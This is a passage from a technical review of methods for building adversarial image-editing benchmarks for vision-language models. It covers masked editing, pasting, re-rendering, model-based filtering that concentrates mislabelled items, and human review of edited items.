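Here the edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The area outside both masks follows no prompt but can adjust to fit the edit, which avoids an abrupt border. If the two masks together cover the whole image, the method works much like ordinary inpainting with a single mask.

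After automatic filtering, Pérez-García and colleagues had 628 edited images with a drain but no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set. A detector trained on CANDID-PTX scored 93.3% on the real test images and 17.9% on the edited ones. Most of the edits evidently did remove the pneumothorax, because a second detector, also trained to locate pneumothoraces and drains, scored 81.7% on the edited images. Failed edits are therefore unlikely to explain most of the first detector's drop. These edits changed the correct answer from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax". An edit meant to preserve the answer would use the keep mask to cover the evidence and the edit mask to mark where the distractor goes.

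The masks also have to come from a reliable source. DiffEdit, an earlier method, uses the diffusion model itself to predict the region to edit. Pérez-García and colleagues compared its masks with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax and found an overlap of only 18.4 out of 100. The predicted masks often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. An annotator or a separate segmentation model should draw the keep mask, because an editor that has learned a misleading association is poorly suited to choosing which regions to protect from it.

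In the earlier test, RadEdit reached an overlap of 93.9 by combining masks with a form of inversion that records the random noise for each denoising step as well as the starting noise. With a simpler inversion that records only the starting noise, its overlap fell to 86.2. The better inversion raised LANCE's overlap only from 78.9 to 80.1, so keeping the lungs in place most accurately required both the masks and the noise recorded for each step.

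### Why pixels outside the mask can change

RadEdit applies its masks in the compressed latent space, and restoring the latent values exactly doesn't restore the pixels exactly. If each latent cell represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels, a mask can follow an object's outline only to the nearest block. The decoder uses neighbouring cells to compute each pixel, so changing one cell can affect pixels in the blocks around it. The compression itself also loses some detail.

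A route number that measures 20 × 30 pixels has the area of only about nine cells, so a slight decoding error could blur a 3 into an 8.

The remedy is to copy the original pixels back after decoding. If z′ is the edited latent image and Dec the decoder, the final picture is

I′ = M ⊙ I + (1 − M) ⊙ Dec(z′)

Every pixel with M = 1 now matches the original exactly. In VICO, Lu and colleagues pass the protected mask to an external image editor but don't describe a step that guarantees this match, so the protection depends on how well the editor follows the mask.

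Copying pixels back can leave a visible seam where the original meets the edit. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, reduce the seam by blending the two gradually. SABRE is a pipeline for building difficult VLM tests, and its reviewers can repair a small defect without regenerating the whole picture. The reviewer draws a box around the defect and writes a repair instruction. The software crops a patch P that includes some of the surroundings, marks the target region and sends only this patch to a Gemini image editor. The editor returns a repaired patch P̃, and the software computes

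P* = A ⊙ P̃ + (1 − A) ⊙ P

The soft mask A is close to 1 over the repair and falls smoothly to 0 towards the edge of the patch. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the original and 140 in the repair, it ends up at 140 where A = 1, at 120 where A = 0.5 and at 100 where A = 0. The software then puts P* back into the picture. The editor never receives the rest of the picture, so it can't change anything there. But the transition zone is a mixture of the original and the repair, which could make small print illegible, so the reviewer should draw the box well clear of any evidence.

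Lan and colleagues tested the repair tool in a user study with 20 pictures. In each picture, a red box marked the object to remove, and participants chose the most natural and seamless of four anonymous results, shown in random order. Twenty people completed the study, making 400 choices.

| Method | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Gemini edits the whole picture from a prompt | 16 |
| OpenCV inpainting (a conventional, non-generative method) | 0 |
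| Gemini patch, pasted with a hard edge | 10 |
| Gemini patch, blended with a soft mask | 374 |

The hard-edged and blended versions used the same generated patch, so the difference between them comes from the blending alone. The study doesn't show whether the repaired items could still be answered, because participants judged appearance, although the instructions said that everything outside the box should stay the same. Participants also saw only removals, while a distractor has to be added or swapped in. Each person picked one favourite per picture, which shows that the blended result usually looked best but not how bad the others were.

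### Pasting by program

A program can add a distractor without passing the original picture through a generative model. Bae and colleagues did this for the mathematical diagrams in Idis. Their program leaves the diagram unchanged, adds a blank area to its right and places the extra figures only there. They explain that the distractors therefore can't remove or hide anything needed to solve the problem.

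Simple pasting was mostly avoided when adding objects to photographs because it can look artificial, and a model may comment that the picture seems to be a composite instead of reasoning about what it shows. Pasting suits diagrams better than generative editing does. A drawn triangle next to another drawn triangle doesn't need matching light or perspective, so a generative editor would add little realism. An editor that redraws the page could also alter a thin line, a right-angle mark or a digit, any one of which can determine the answer.

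Pasting preserves all the original evidence, but it can make the question ambiguous. Bae and colleagues sometimes added a figure from the same family as the original, such as a second circle next to a circle problem. If both circles have a centre labelled O, a question about circle O could refer to either one. A program could avoid many of these cases by relabelling the added figure with letters that the question doesn't use.

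The blank area could itself make small labels harder to read, because a VLM that limits input size will shrink the wider picture, including the diagram.

### Re-rendering a structured description

Pasting preserves every original pixel, but someone must still judge whether the answer holds. If the picture comes from a structured description, a program can compute the answer after the edit, even if the new rendering changes every pixel.

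Lu and colleagues do this with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each picture comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and their spatial relations, and each question comes with a small program that computes its answer from the graph. An edit can change an object's colour, material, size or shape, add or remove an object, or move one. The pipeline renders the edited graph with the original camera and lighting settings and runs the question program again. For a question about the number of red cubes, the program is

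count(filter(color=red, shape=cube))

Turning one red cube blue lowers the answer by one, while adding a blue sphere doesn't change it. VICO can use both edits because its training data only needs correct answers. Someone building an adversarial benchmark would keep only the edits that don't change the answer.

The pipeline discards edits that fail to render, that prevent the program from running, or that make the question ambiguous. For example, it discards an edit that adds a second cube if the question asks for the colour of "the cube". There is no stated rule about hidden objects. A new sphere could cover a red cube completely, and the program would still count the cube because it remains in the graph, giving an answer that matches the scene but not the picture. A benchmark builder could prevent this by setting a minimum number of visible pixels for each object.

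### A chart with three bars

Charts from ChartQA, a collection of questions about charts, come with a data table. In VICO, the planner edits the table, and a plotting program draws the chart again. Unlike CLEVR, the chart questions have no programs attached, so Lu and colleagues use a two-tier rule based on where the answer appears in the table:

- In Tier 1, the original answer matches exactly one value in the table. The planner may change values or add rows, and the pipeline takes the new answer from the same row name and column as before.
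- In Tier 2, the answer matches no value or several. The planner may change only the style of the chart, and the answer stays the same.

The pipeline rejects a Tier 1 edit if it removes or duplicates the row that holds the answer, or removes the answer's column. It rejects a Tier 2 edit if any value changes. It also discards tables with an invalid format, tables without numbers and charts that fail to render.

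Suppose a chart shows sales of 40, 55 and 30 over three years, and an edit changes the 30 to 60. The edit preserves the answer to "What were sales in year two?" but changes the answer to "Which year was highest?" from year two to year three. When applied to four questions, the two-tier rule works for some but not others.

| Question | Answer before | Correct answer after | Result of the two-tier rule |
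|---|---|---|---|
| What were sales in year two? | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Which year was highest? | year two | year three | Edit rejected |
| How much did sales rise from year one to year two? | 15 | 15 | Edit rejected |
| What was the highest sales figure? | 55 | 60 | 55 |

The rule handles the first two questions correctly but is stricter than necessary for the question about the rise in sales. The number 15 isn't in the table, so the rule blocks every change to the data, even a change to year three that doesn't affect the answer.

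The last question causes the most serious problem. The answer 55 matches exactly one value, so the item falls into Tier 1, and the pipeline looks up year two again. It keeps 55 as the reference answer although the highest figure is now 60. A model that reads the new chart correctly would be marked wrong, even with ChartQA's 5% tolerance for numbers. Tier 1 edits can also add rows with values close to the correct one, and if the correct value is the maximum, a new value can easily exceed it.

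The rule fails here because it checks where the answer appears in the table, not which operation produces it. Looking up year two and finding the maximum both give 55 for the original table, but they are different operations. A program for each question, as in CLEVR, would distinguish them and would also allow the harmless edit to the question about the rise. Writing or checking those programs would take more work than matching a number.

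A correct table doesn't guarantee a readable chart. If the original chart prints 55 above the bar and the new one shows only the bar, a viewer may be unable to tell 55 from 54. Extra rows can also crowd the labels until they overlap. Someone has to look at the rendered chart to check for such problems.

### How often the rules fail

Lu and colleagues don't report how many edits each rule rejected, or how many of the accepted items had a wrong answer. Their test with 20% failed edits doesn't supply these rates, because they chose the percentage and created the failures themselves. They replaced 10% of the training images with blank white pictures, and left another 10% unedited but paired them with the answers for the edited versions. Neither kind of failure resembles a second lamp that makes a question ambiguous. For CLEVR, the question program gives good reason to trust the answers as long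 as the relevant objects are visible. There is no comparable evidence for photographs, so finding out how often the answer stayed correct would require checking a sample of accepted edits.

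## Selecting edits that make a model fail

Reviewing every edited picture takes time, so some benchmark builders use a model to filter them first. The model answers each candidate item, and people review only the items it gets wrong. This produces a hard test with less human work, but it also selects items with wrong reference answers, because a correct reply to one of them counts as an error.

### From a specification to a test

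Lan and colleagues built SABRE around such a filter. A designer describes the weakness to test and lists the fields that each item needs. GPT-5.4 turns this description into specifications, which contain the image prompts, the questions and the reference answers, so the answers exist before the pictures do. Image models then generate the pictures and edit them where the specification calls for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash answers the questions, and the pipeline discards what it gets right. Reviewers can accept, correct, repair or reject the rest. If M is the filter model and y the reference answer, the finished benchmark is

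{(I, q, y) : M(I, q) ≠ y, and a reviewer accepts the item}

The main benchmark built this way, SABRE-Prior, tests whether VLMs report what a picture shows or what they would expect it to show. It has four parts with 100 cases each:

- Context replaces an expected object with an odd one, such as a roll of masking tape in a warehouse with a bagel.
- Texture gives a familiar object the wrong material, such as a mug with a furry surface.
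- Attribute changes the number of parts, as in a chair with five legs.
- Language Elicitation asks about something the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box. The correct option is "unknown".

Each Context or Texture case has an original image, an edited image and two questions about each image. Every other case has one image and one question. In total, there are 400 cases, 600 images and 1,000 questions.

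Most of SABRE's edits change the correct answer. For example, the answer to "Is a roll of masking tape visible?" is yes for the original warehouse image and no for the edited one. SABRE therefore provides evidence about how to select and review edited items, but not about whether an edit can mislead a model when the correct answer stays the same.

### Scores under strict marking

The six models averaged 22.6%. A Context or Texture case counts as correct only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The last column is the plain average of the four parts.

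| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language Elicitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (filter) | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

Strict marking prevents a model from earning credit by always answering yes, which would get half the questions right. It also makes the models look worse than their accuracy on individual questions would. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 66% of the individual Context questions correctly, the highest share of the six models, but didn't complete any cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 63% correctly and completed ten cases, the most of any model.

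The separate Context questions show where the cases fail. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, with the correct reply in brackets.

| Model | Original: expected object? (yes) | Original: odd object? (no) | Edited: expected object? (no) | Edited: odd object? (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 94 | 33 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85 | 84 | 17 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 93 | 85 | 10 | 68 |
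| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97 | 82 | 0 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 67 | 3 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97 | 62 | 7 | 88 |

Most failures occur when a model is asked whether the replaced object is still there. Gemini got this wrong in all 100 cases, although it usually noticed the odd object put in its place, such as the bagel. A habit of answering yes can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini correctly answered no in 82% of cases where the odd object was absent. Lan and colleagues attribute such errors to the models' expectations about familiar scenes. But if a crowded shelf held a second roll of tape, the same answers would be correct, so the reviewers have to search the picture for other copies of the replaced object.

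The results also cover only quick answers. Four of the six models ran with reasoning switched off, and the five that ran through an API could write at most 16 tokens.

Two methods that need no retraining failed to help Qwen 3.5. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the picture with those for a distorted copy, lowered the average from 23.0% to 19.5%. Set-of-Mark, which draws labelled markers on regions of the picture to direct the model's attention, lowered it to 16.8%. Most of both declines came from Texture, which fell from 46% to 34% and 24% respectively. The other parts changed by only two to four cases out of 100, which could be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neither method is a general fix, but its evidence about their effects on Context and Attribute is weak.

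Two small pilots applied the same pipeline to counting objects in dense scenes and locating shapes in a three-dimensional grid. No model answered more than one of the 20 counting items correctly, and every model got all 20 spatial items wrong. A model that solves one in ten such items on average would still get all 20 wrong about 12% of the time.

### How a filter concentrates invalid items

Suppose an editor produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are invalid. The filter model misses 20% of the valid items because they are hard, and 90% of the invalid ones because their reference answers are wrong or debatable. It passes on

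0.20 × 900 = 180 valid items and 0.90 × 100 = 90 invalid ones

Invalid items now make up a third of the 270 candidates, up from 10% before filtering. If reviewers catch 90% of the invalid items and reject no valid ones, 9 invalid items remain among 189, or 4.8%. Without the filter, the same reviewers would have left 10 invalid items among 910, or 1.1%.

In general, if b is the share of invalid candidates, and the filter model misses a fraction m_v of the valid items and m_b of the invalid ones, the invalid share before review is

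b · m_b / (b · m_b + (1 − b) · m_v)

A better filter model has a smaller m_v, but m_b stays high, since a model that reads the picture correctly will disagree with a wrong reference answer. The problem therefore grows as models improve. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Valid items the filter model misses | Valid items kept | Invalid items kept | Invalid share before review | Invalid share after review |
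|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 90 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 180 | 90 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% | 16.7% |

In the last row, a model that answered every item correctly would score only 83%.

These numbers are invented, but a cost estimate for SABRE's Context part gives a rough comparison. Lan and colleagues estimate that about 50 of 100 candidates survive the filter, and that reviewers accept 30 of those as they are, accept 10 after a local repair and reject 10. So two in five of the candidates that reach reviewers are faulty. The estimate doesn't include how many of the 50 discarded candidates are faulty, so we can't calculate how much the filter raises the share of faulty candidates.

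Invalid items alone are unlikely to explain scores as low as SABRE's. Even if a third of the items were invalid and a model that scored 22.6% overall missed all of them, it would have answered only 34% of the valid items correctly. Selection lowers scores much more, because the builders chose items that a similar model had failed.

### Mislabelled items in existing tests

Label errors can become very concentrated, as a case from language models shows. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) studies ways to estimate a model's performance from a few well-chosen test items. One method failed on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers found that 75% of the 45 sentences whose labels a strong model had given a probability below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, were mislabelled, as were 67% of the 136 sentences below 5%. When they removed these sentences,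 the method worked again. It had also worked when a smaller model chose the items. This fits the calculation above, because a weaker model's misses include more sentences that are correctly labelled but hard.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks built by keeping images that models get wrong. For 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, none of the accepted labels is correct. Across the filters studied, the share of label errors followed a single curve that depends mainly on how many images the filter kept. The same curve predicted the share of disputed answers among questions that VLMs fail to within 1.6 percentage points.

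This increase does not always occur. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, but its label error rate is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. People wrote AdVQA's questions to defeat a model, and the researchers expected more disputed answers than in the ordinary VQA v2 but measured fewer. Careful checking after the filter may explain these results. If so, a harsh filter is acceptable as long as the review is correspondingly strict.

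### The filter model's own score

If a deterministic model took the same test again, with nothing changed since the filter, it would score zero. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of all candidates correctly, and A is the filter. On the items that survive, A scores 0%, while B's score is

P(B is right | A is wrong)

If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B still scores 80% on the filtered test. If B fails 70% of the items A fails, it scores 30%. In both cases the test ranks B above A, although the two models are equally good. Any other equally good model would rank higher the less its mistakes resembled A's.

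Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on Context, as expected because it was the filter, but it tied for first place on Texture with 52% and led on Attribute with 26%. Something must have changed between the filter and the final test. Reviewers repaired some pictures and corrected some answers, but changes at the rate estimated for Context would be too few to account for 52 solved Texture cases. Gemini's answers may also have varied between runs or settings. If a model solves an item 70% of the time, a filter that asks each question once will still keep that item three times in ten, and the model will usually solve it on the second attempt. Lan and colleagues say that Gemini's low score partly reflects its role as the filter, which seems right for Context, but the Texture score needs more explanation.

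### Rankings on filtered test sets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these effects on text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four datasets. Their filter, a version of the AFLite algorithm, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. The researchers ran the filter with each model in turn and evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

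Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Rankings became unstable, partly because the scores were so close that a few items could change a model's position. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is expected when most of the remaining items are too hard for any of the models.

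Filtering also biased the ranking against any tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the filter. Such a model almost always fell, usually by several places, and never rose. A similar bias appeared in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote examples to defeat a particular model. In its second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance.

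Annotators also disagreed more about the items that remained after filtering. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and their agreement was lower in sets filtered with stronger models and high among the examples that the algorithm removed in its first pass. Low agreement can mean that an item is mislabelled, ambiguous or hard enough for careless annotators to get wrong, and the data don't separate these causes. A score based on one reference answer treats all three alike, so comparisons between models come to depend on the most disputed items.

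Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models might spread the disadvantage more evenly. They expect this to require far more resources and to leave the disagreement problem unsolved, since filtering with each model in their study disproportionately selected disputed items. If anything, an item that several good models all fail seems more likely to be labelled with a wrong answer. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a benchmark's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

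SABRE partly follows that advice by testing five models that were not used in the filtering. They scored between 17.8% and 31.3%, which shows that Gemini's failures are widely shared. This finding is useful for a benchmark of weaknesses because the other models would have scored high if the failures were specific to Gemini.

The five scores don't show how often these models fail on pictures of this kind in general. Gemini solved about half of the Context candidates in the cost estimate before the filter removed them, and the other models might have solved many of those too. The filter also weakens comparisons with older benchmarks. Gemini scored between 60.3% and 90.0% on five of them and 22.3% on SABRE-Prior, but only SABRE-Prior's items were selected because Gemini failed them, and the scoring rules differ. Running all six models on a random, reviewed sample of candidates from before the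 filter would give a fairer estimate of the edits' difficulty.

### Items the model solves half the time

VICO, which edits pictures to train a VLM, aims for a different level of difficulty. Lu and colleagues have the VLM answer each edited item eight times and compute its pass rate p̂, the share of correct answers. The editing model, or rewriter, receives the reward

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), with β = 4

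This reward comes from *GenEnv* (2025), where a simulator earns it for giving a language-model agent tasks that match the agent's current ability. The reward is 1 when the VLM gets four of eight answers right, 0.78 when it gets two or six right, and 0.37 when it gets none or all eight right.

The case for aiming at one half comes from the way reinforcement learning uses right and wrong answers. Give each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and subtract the average reward p. Correct answers, which occur with probability p, then push the model with weight 1 − p, and wrong answers, which occur with probability 1 − p, push it with weight −p. The average update is

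p(1 − p) · Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average directions that correct and wrong answers push in. If the size of Δ doesn't depend much on p, the update is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. An item that the model always fails, which is what SABRE looks for, gives it nothing to learn from.

In practice, a pass-rate cut-off has more influence than the reward on which edits are selected. The rewriter learns only from edits with a pass rate between 0.35 and 0.65, meaning three, four or five correct answers out of eight. Within that range the reward is either 0.94 or 1. The training data contain four copies of each edit with three or five correct answers and five copies of each edit with four, so the shape of the reward curve makes little difference.

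The two selection rules let through different kinds of invalid item. If the reference answer is plainly wrong, a competent VLM will fail all eight attempts, so the item passes SABRE's filter but falls outside VICO's range. If two answers are defensible and the VLM alternates between them, its pass rate will be close to one half and the item will receive VICO's full reward, so VICO still needs its rules against ambiguity.

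The rewriter moved the average difficulty in the intended direction. On ChartQA, the VLM's pass rate in the first round was 0.85 on unedited items and 0.62 on edited ones. By the third round, the average pass rate on edited items was 0.50, as it would be with perfect calibration, but only 21% of the edits fell within the target range, down from 53% in the first round. The average must therefore have come mostly from a mixture of items that were too easy and items that were too hard.

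By the fifth round the average had fallen to 0.375 and only 11% of edits were in range. Lu and colleagues say the fall confirms their model, which penalises heavy edits, so that the best target moves from 0.5 towards the pass rate on unedited items as the VLM improves. But the pass rate on unedited charts was 0.89 in that round, so their model predicts a target above 0.5, and the average fell below it. A simpler explanation is that the rewriter made the charts too hard.

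### What the training achieved

VICO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on ChartQA from 76.9% to 89.1% in four rounds. Of the 2,500 test items, 365 went from wrong to right and 64 from right to wrong. Several controls help to locate the source of the gain:

| Training | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9 |
| VICO loop, editing only the text | 77.2 |
| VICO loop, rewriter without prior training | 78.6 |
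| Fixed set of edits from the model itself | 78.6 |
| Supervised training, no edits | 79.4 |
| Fixed set of edits from GPT-5 | 80.1 |
| Fixed set of edits from Nano Banana | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no edits | 83.8 |
| Full VICO | 89.1 |

Reinforcement learning without any edits accounts for 6.9 of the 12.2 points, which leaves 5.3 for the edits and the loop. The untrained rewriter often wrote commands that didn't run. The full version had first learned from edits that GPT-5 proposed, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of this step. None of these controls drops the difficulty reward while keeping the trained rewriter and the repeated rounds, so the value of aiming for a pass rate of one half is untested.

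The gains extended beyond charts. The base model averaged 63.2 across nine benchmarks, and versions of VICO trained on charts, CLEVR scenes and photographs averaged 68.6, 68.4 and 67.9. Reinforcement learning without edits, using the same three training sources, averaged 66.0, 65.4 and 62.3. The gap between the two methods is widest for photographs, but there the model trained without edits scored below the base model, mainly because its score on the BLINK benchmark fell from 68.9 to 57.2.

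The main results have no error bars. Three repetitions of the first round on CLEVR gave ChartQA scores from 84.5% to 85.2%, a range of 0.7 points. The overall gain is clearly larger than this range, but the change from the third round to the fourth (0.65 points) and the decline in the fifth (0.18 points) fall within it.

The photographs are the part of VICO most relevant to adversarial editing, because edits to them must preserve the answer. The VLM's pass rate on the unedited photographs was only about 0.21, so the rewriter mostly had to make them easier, for instance by removing a crowd and traffic signs from a street. In the first round, the edits raised the pass rate to 0.65. A VLM trained this way has had more practice with simplified pictures than with added distractors, and a high score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't show that it would resist distractors.

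## Checking that edited items can still be answered

Keeping only the edited items that a model gets wrong raises the share of invalid items, so the benchmark's quality depends on the check that follows. Builders use human reviewers, other models or both. The checks differ in what they test and in how much information the reviewer already has about the item.

### What a check has to establish

For each edited item, a complete check answers four questions:

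- Did the editor carry out the instruction?
- Is the evidence for the answer still visible?
- Does the question have only one defensible answer?
- Is that answer the reference answer?

Lan and colleagues accept an item into SABRE only if it meets the same four conditions. Three of the conditions (visible evidence, a single answer and a correct reference) together define answer preservation, A(I′, q) = {a}.

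If the editor fails to make the requested change, an answer-preserving item stays valid but tests nothing new. For example, if a distractor lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points but the editor leaves it out of 10% of the images, the measured drop is only 4.5 points. Invalid items usually make the drop look larger, because correct answers are marked wrong. When an edit is meant to change the answer, leaving it out also makes the item invalid, since the image still supports the old answer.

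### Three human reviews

Human experts examined every item generated for Distract-Bench and removed any that failed one of three required criteria. According to Sun and colleagues, a distractor must carry obvious meaning, be true and look plausible, and be irrelevant to the question. A fourth, optional criterion is that it leads towards a wrong answer.

None of these criteria directly covers whether the rest of the picture stayed intact, because they all describe the distractor. GPT-Image2 produced a new picture for each item, so it could have changed a side length in a geometry problem from 6 to 8 while adding a distractor that met every criterion. An expert who compared the edited picture with the original would probably notice, but the paper doesn't mention such a comparison when describing the review. Of the 800 source items, 294 (37%) are missing from the final benchmark, and the paper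 doesn't report how many of these had an altered answer and how many merely looked implausible.

For the edited photographs in Idis, Bae and colleagues had annotators look for five faults:

- the main object has disappeared or changed;
- the distractor isn't the intended one;
- an object from another class has appeared;
- the distractor covers the main object;
- the picture contains text that gives away the class.

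The editor regenerated faulty pictures, and annotators reviewed them again. All 4,050 photographs appear in all twelve edited versions, so the builders evidently didn't drop any for being hard to edit. This keeps the versions comparable, but repeated attempts give reviewers more chances to miss a fault. For example, if the editor fails on 90% of attempts with a difficult photograph and reviewers miss 10% of the failures, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a good picture and a 9% chance of producing a faulty one that passes. The risk of a faulty item is 9% if the builders drop the photograph after one rejected attempt, but 9/19, or 47%, if they keep trying until a picture passes.

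Such photographs must have been rare in Idis, where annotators sent back only 0.76% of the pictures. The editor may have been reliable, or the review may have been lenient. Checking 48,600 pictures once takes 135 hours, even at ten seconds each. None of the five criteria excludes an added object, such as the large tyre, that could be taken for the "main object".

SABRE gives its reviewers more information. For items with two pictures, the screen shows the original and edited pictures side by side, with the intended change and a description of where to look. Reviewers draw boxes around the replaced object and its replacement. They then keep the item, flag it for another look, or reject it with a recorded reason, such as a failed edit or unintended changes to the scene. A repaired picture must go through review again.

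| | Distract-Bench | Idis (edited photographs) | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items examined | all generated items | all edited photographs | all items the filter model failed |
| Treatment of faulty items | removal | regeneration and another review | correction, repair or rejection |
| Rejection rate | not stated; 506 of 800 source items remain | 0.76% regenerated | not stated; estimated at 10 in 50 for Context |
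| Number of reviewers | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Agreement between reviewers | not stated | not stated | not stated |

Without the last two rows, a reader can't tell whether a second reviewer would have accepted the same items. Even a reported percentage would need care. If two reviewers each accept 95% of the items at random, they agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

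κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If these two reviewers agree on 94% of the items, κ is only 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In practice, Ding and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about whether the edits were valid in 13% of cases.

### Informed reviewers and blind participants

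SABRE's reviewers see the reference answer, the filter model's answer and whether the two match. Annotators for Idis also have to know which object and which distractor the picture should contain. Reviewers with this information judge whether the reference answer is acceptable, whereas a blind participant has to produce an answer from the picture and question alone, as the model does.

The two tasks catch different faults. If an edit has blurred the route number on a bus, a reviewer who knows that the answer is 38 will probably read it as 38, but some blind participants will write 36 or 88. An informed reviewer may also stop looking after finding the expected evidence. In SABRE's warehouse example, the question is whether a roll of tape is visible anywhere in the picture, but the interface directs the reviewer to the lower shelf of the central bench, where a bagel should have replaced a roll.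 A reviewer who finds the bagel could easily miss a second roll on another shelf, while a blind participant has to search the whole picture.

An informed reviewer, who sees both the original and the edited picture, can tell that an edit changed a digit and explain why the item is faulty. When a blind participant answers 88, the answer alone doesn't show whether they read an altered sign correctly or misread an intact one. Seeing the filter model's answer can also help the reviewer, since a confident "yes" from the model is a reason to look for that second roll.

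Blind testing needs answers to the clean pictures as well as the edited ones, because people also make mistakes on unedited items. Each participant should see only one version of an item, or the answer to the clean picture will influence the answer to the edited one. If people are never distracted, their accuracy falls by

b · (c − w)

where b is the share of invalid items, c is people's accuracy on those items before editing, and w is the share of them on which people still give the reference answer afterwards. With b = 3%, c = 90% and w = 20%, the fall is 2.1 points. In practice, some people will be distracted too, so a fall in human accuracy doesn't prove that items are invalid. Builders could show each participant who missed an item the reference answer and ask whether it is right. Someone who overlooked a detail will usually concede, and someone who found a second reasonable answer can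 explain it.

A blind panel can also screen individual items. Suppose each participant answers a valid item correctly 90% of the time, and an ambiguous item splits people evenly between the reference answer and one other. Requiring at least two of three participants to give the reference answer keeps 97% of the valid items, but also half of the ambiguous ones. Requiring at least four of five keeps 92% of the valid items and 19% of the ambiguous ones. For a benchmark of 506 items with two versions each, five answers per version would come to 5,060 answers. The university-level questions in Distract-Bench would also need participants who know the subject.

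The descriptions of the three reviews don't mention a test of this kind. SABRE's user study hid only the repair method from participants and asked them about appearance. For LANCE, people judged whether the original label was still plausible, so they knew the label when they answered.

### Automatic verification of answer-changing edits

Human review is expensive, and some pipelines replace most of it with a model. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, used one to build CWBench. (They are not the Distract-Bench group.) Their aim was to train a small VLM to change its answers with the visual evidence in the way that a teacher model does. Each item pairs an original picture with an edited one. The question is the same for both, but the correct answer differs. The pipeline works as follows:

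1. A planner, which is itself a VLM, receives the picture, a question with four options and the correct answer. It picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and writes the edit instruction.
2. The editor Qwen-Image-3.0 changes the picture.
3. Another VLM step, the verifier, accepts the pair only if the answer has changed as planned and the rest of the scene has not. Otherwise the planner rewrites the instruction.

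The planner must reject any option that would leave two plausible answers, depend on details too small to see clearly, or require a new camera angle. The planner applies these rules before the edited picture exists, so the verifier has to catch any problems the edit introduces.

Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 4,396 (86.6%) passed a check of the edit itself, and 2,959 of those (67.3%) passed the VLM filter. The first check removed 683 pairs and the filter removed another 1,437, so evidently a pair could be edited successfully and still be unusable.

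The pass rates show how much the checks rejected, not how many of the accepted pairs are valid. The main account of the pipeline gives no rate of agreement between the verifier and people. The model scores offer some indirect evidence. All the models that Sun and colleagues compared did better on the edited pictures than on the originals:

| Model | Original pictures (%) | Edited pictures (%) | Both correct (%) |
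|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 43.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 62.0 | 79.5 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on pairs | 78.1 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

Selection is a likely cause. The planner avoids small details, and the verifier keeps edited pictures in which a VLM can recognise the new answer, so VLMs should find these pictures easier. The original answers come from existing datasets and may contain more errors and depend on harder details.

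Sun and colleagues also report that the three large models were right about exactly one picture in 36% to 47% of pairs, and attribute this to weak use of visual evidence. But invalid pairs produce the same pattern. If an edit failed and the picture still supports the old answer, a model that reads both pictures correctly will be marked right on the original and wrong on the edited one. A wrong reference answer for the original has the reverse effect. Invalid pairs probably don't account for most of these cases, but only a human check of the accepted pairs could show how many they explain.

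In a further test, the researchers replaced each question with one unrelated to the edited region, so an edit that had changed the answer became a distractor. The trained 4B model scored 73.6%, up from 59.9% before training. The verifier's approval of the original pair doesn't cover the new question, which needs its own check against the edited picture.

### Checking distractors and choosing among edits

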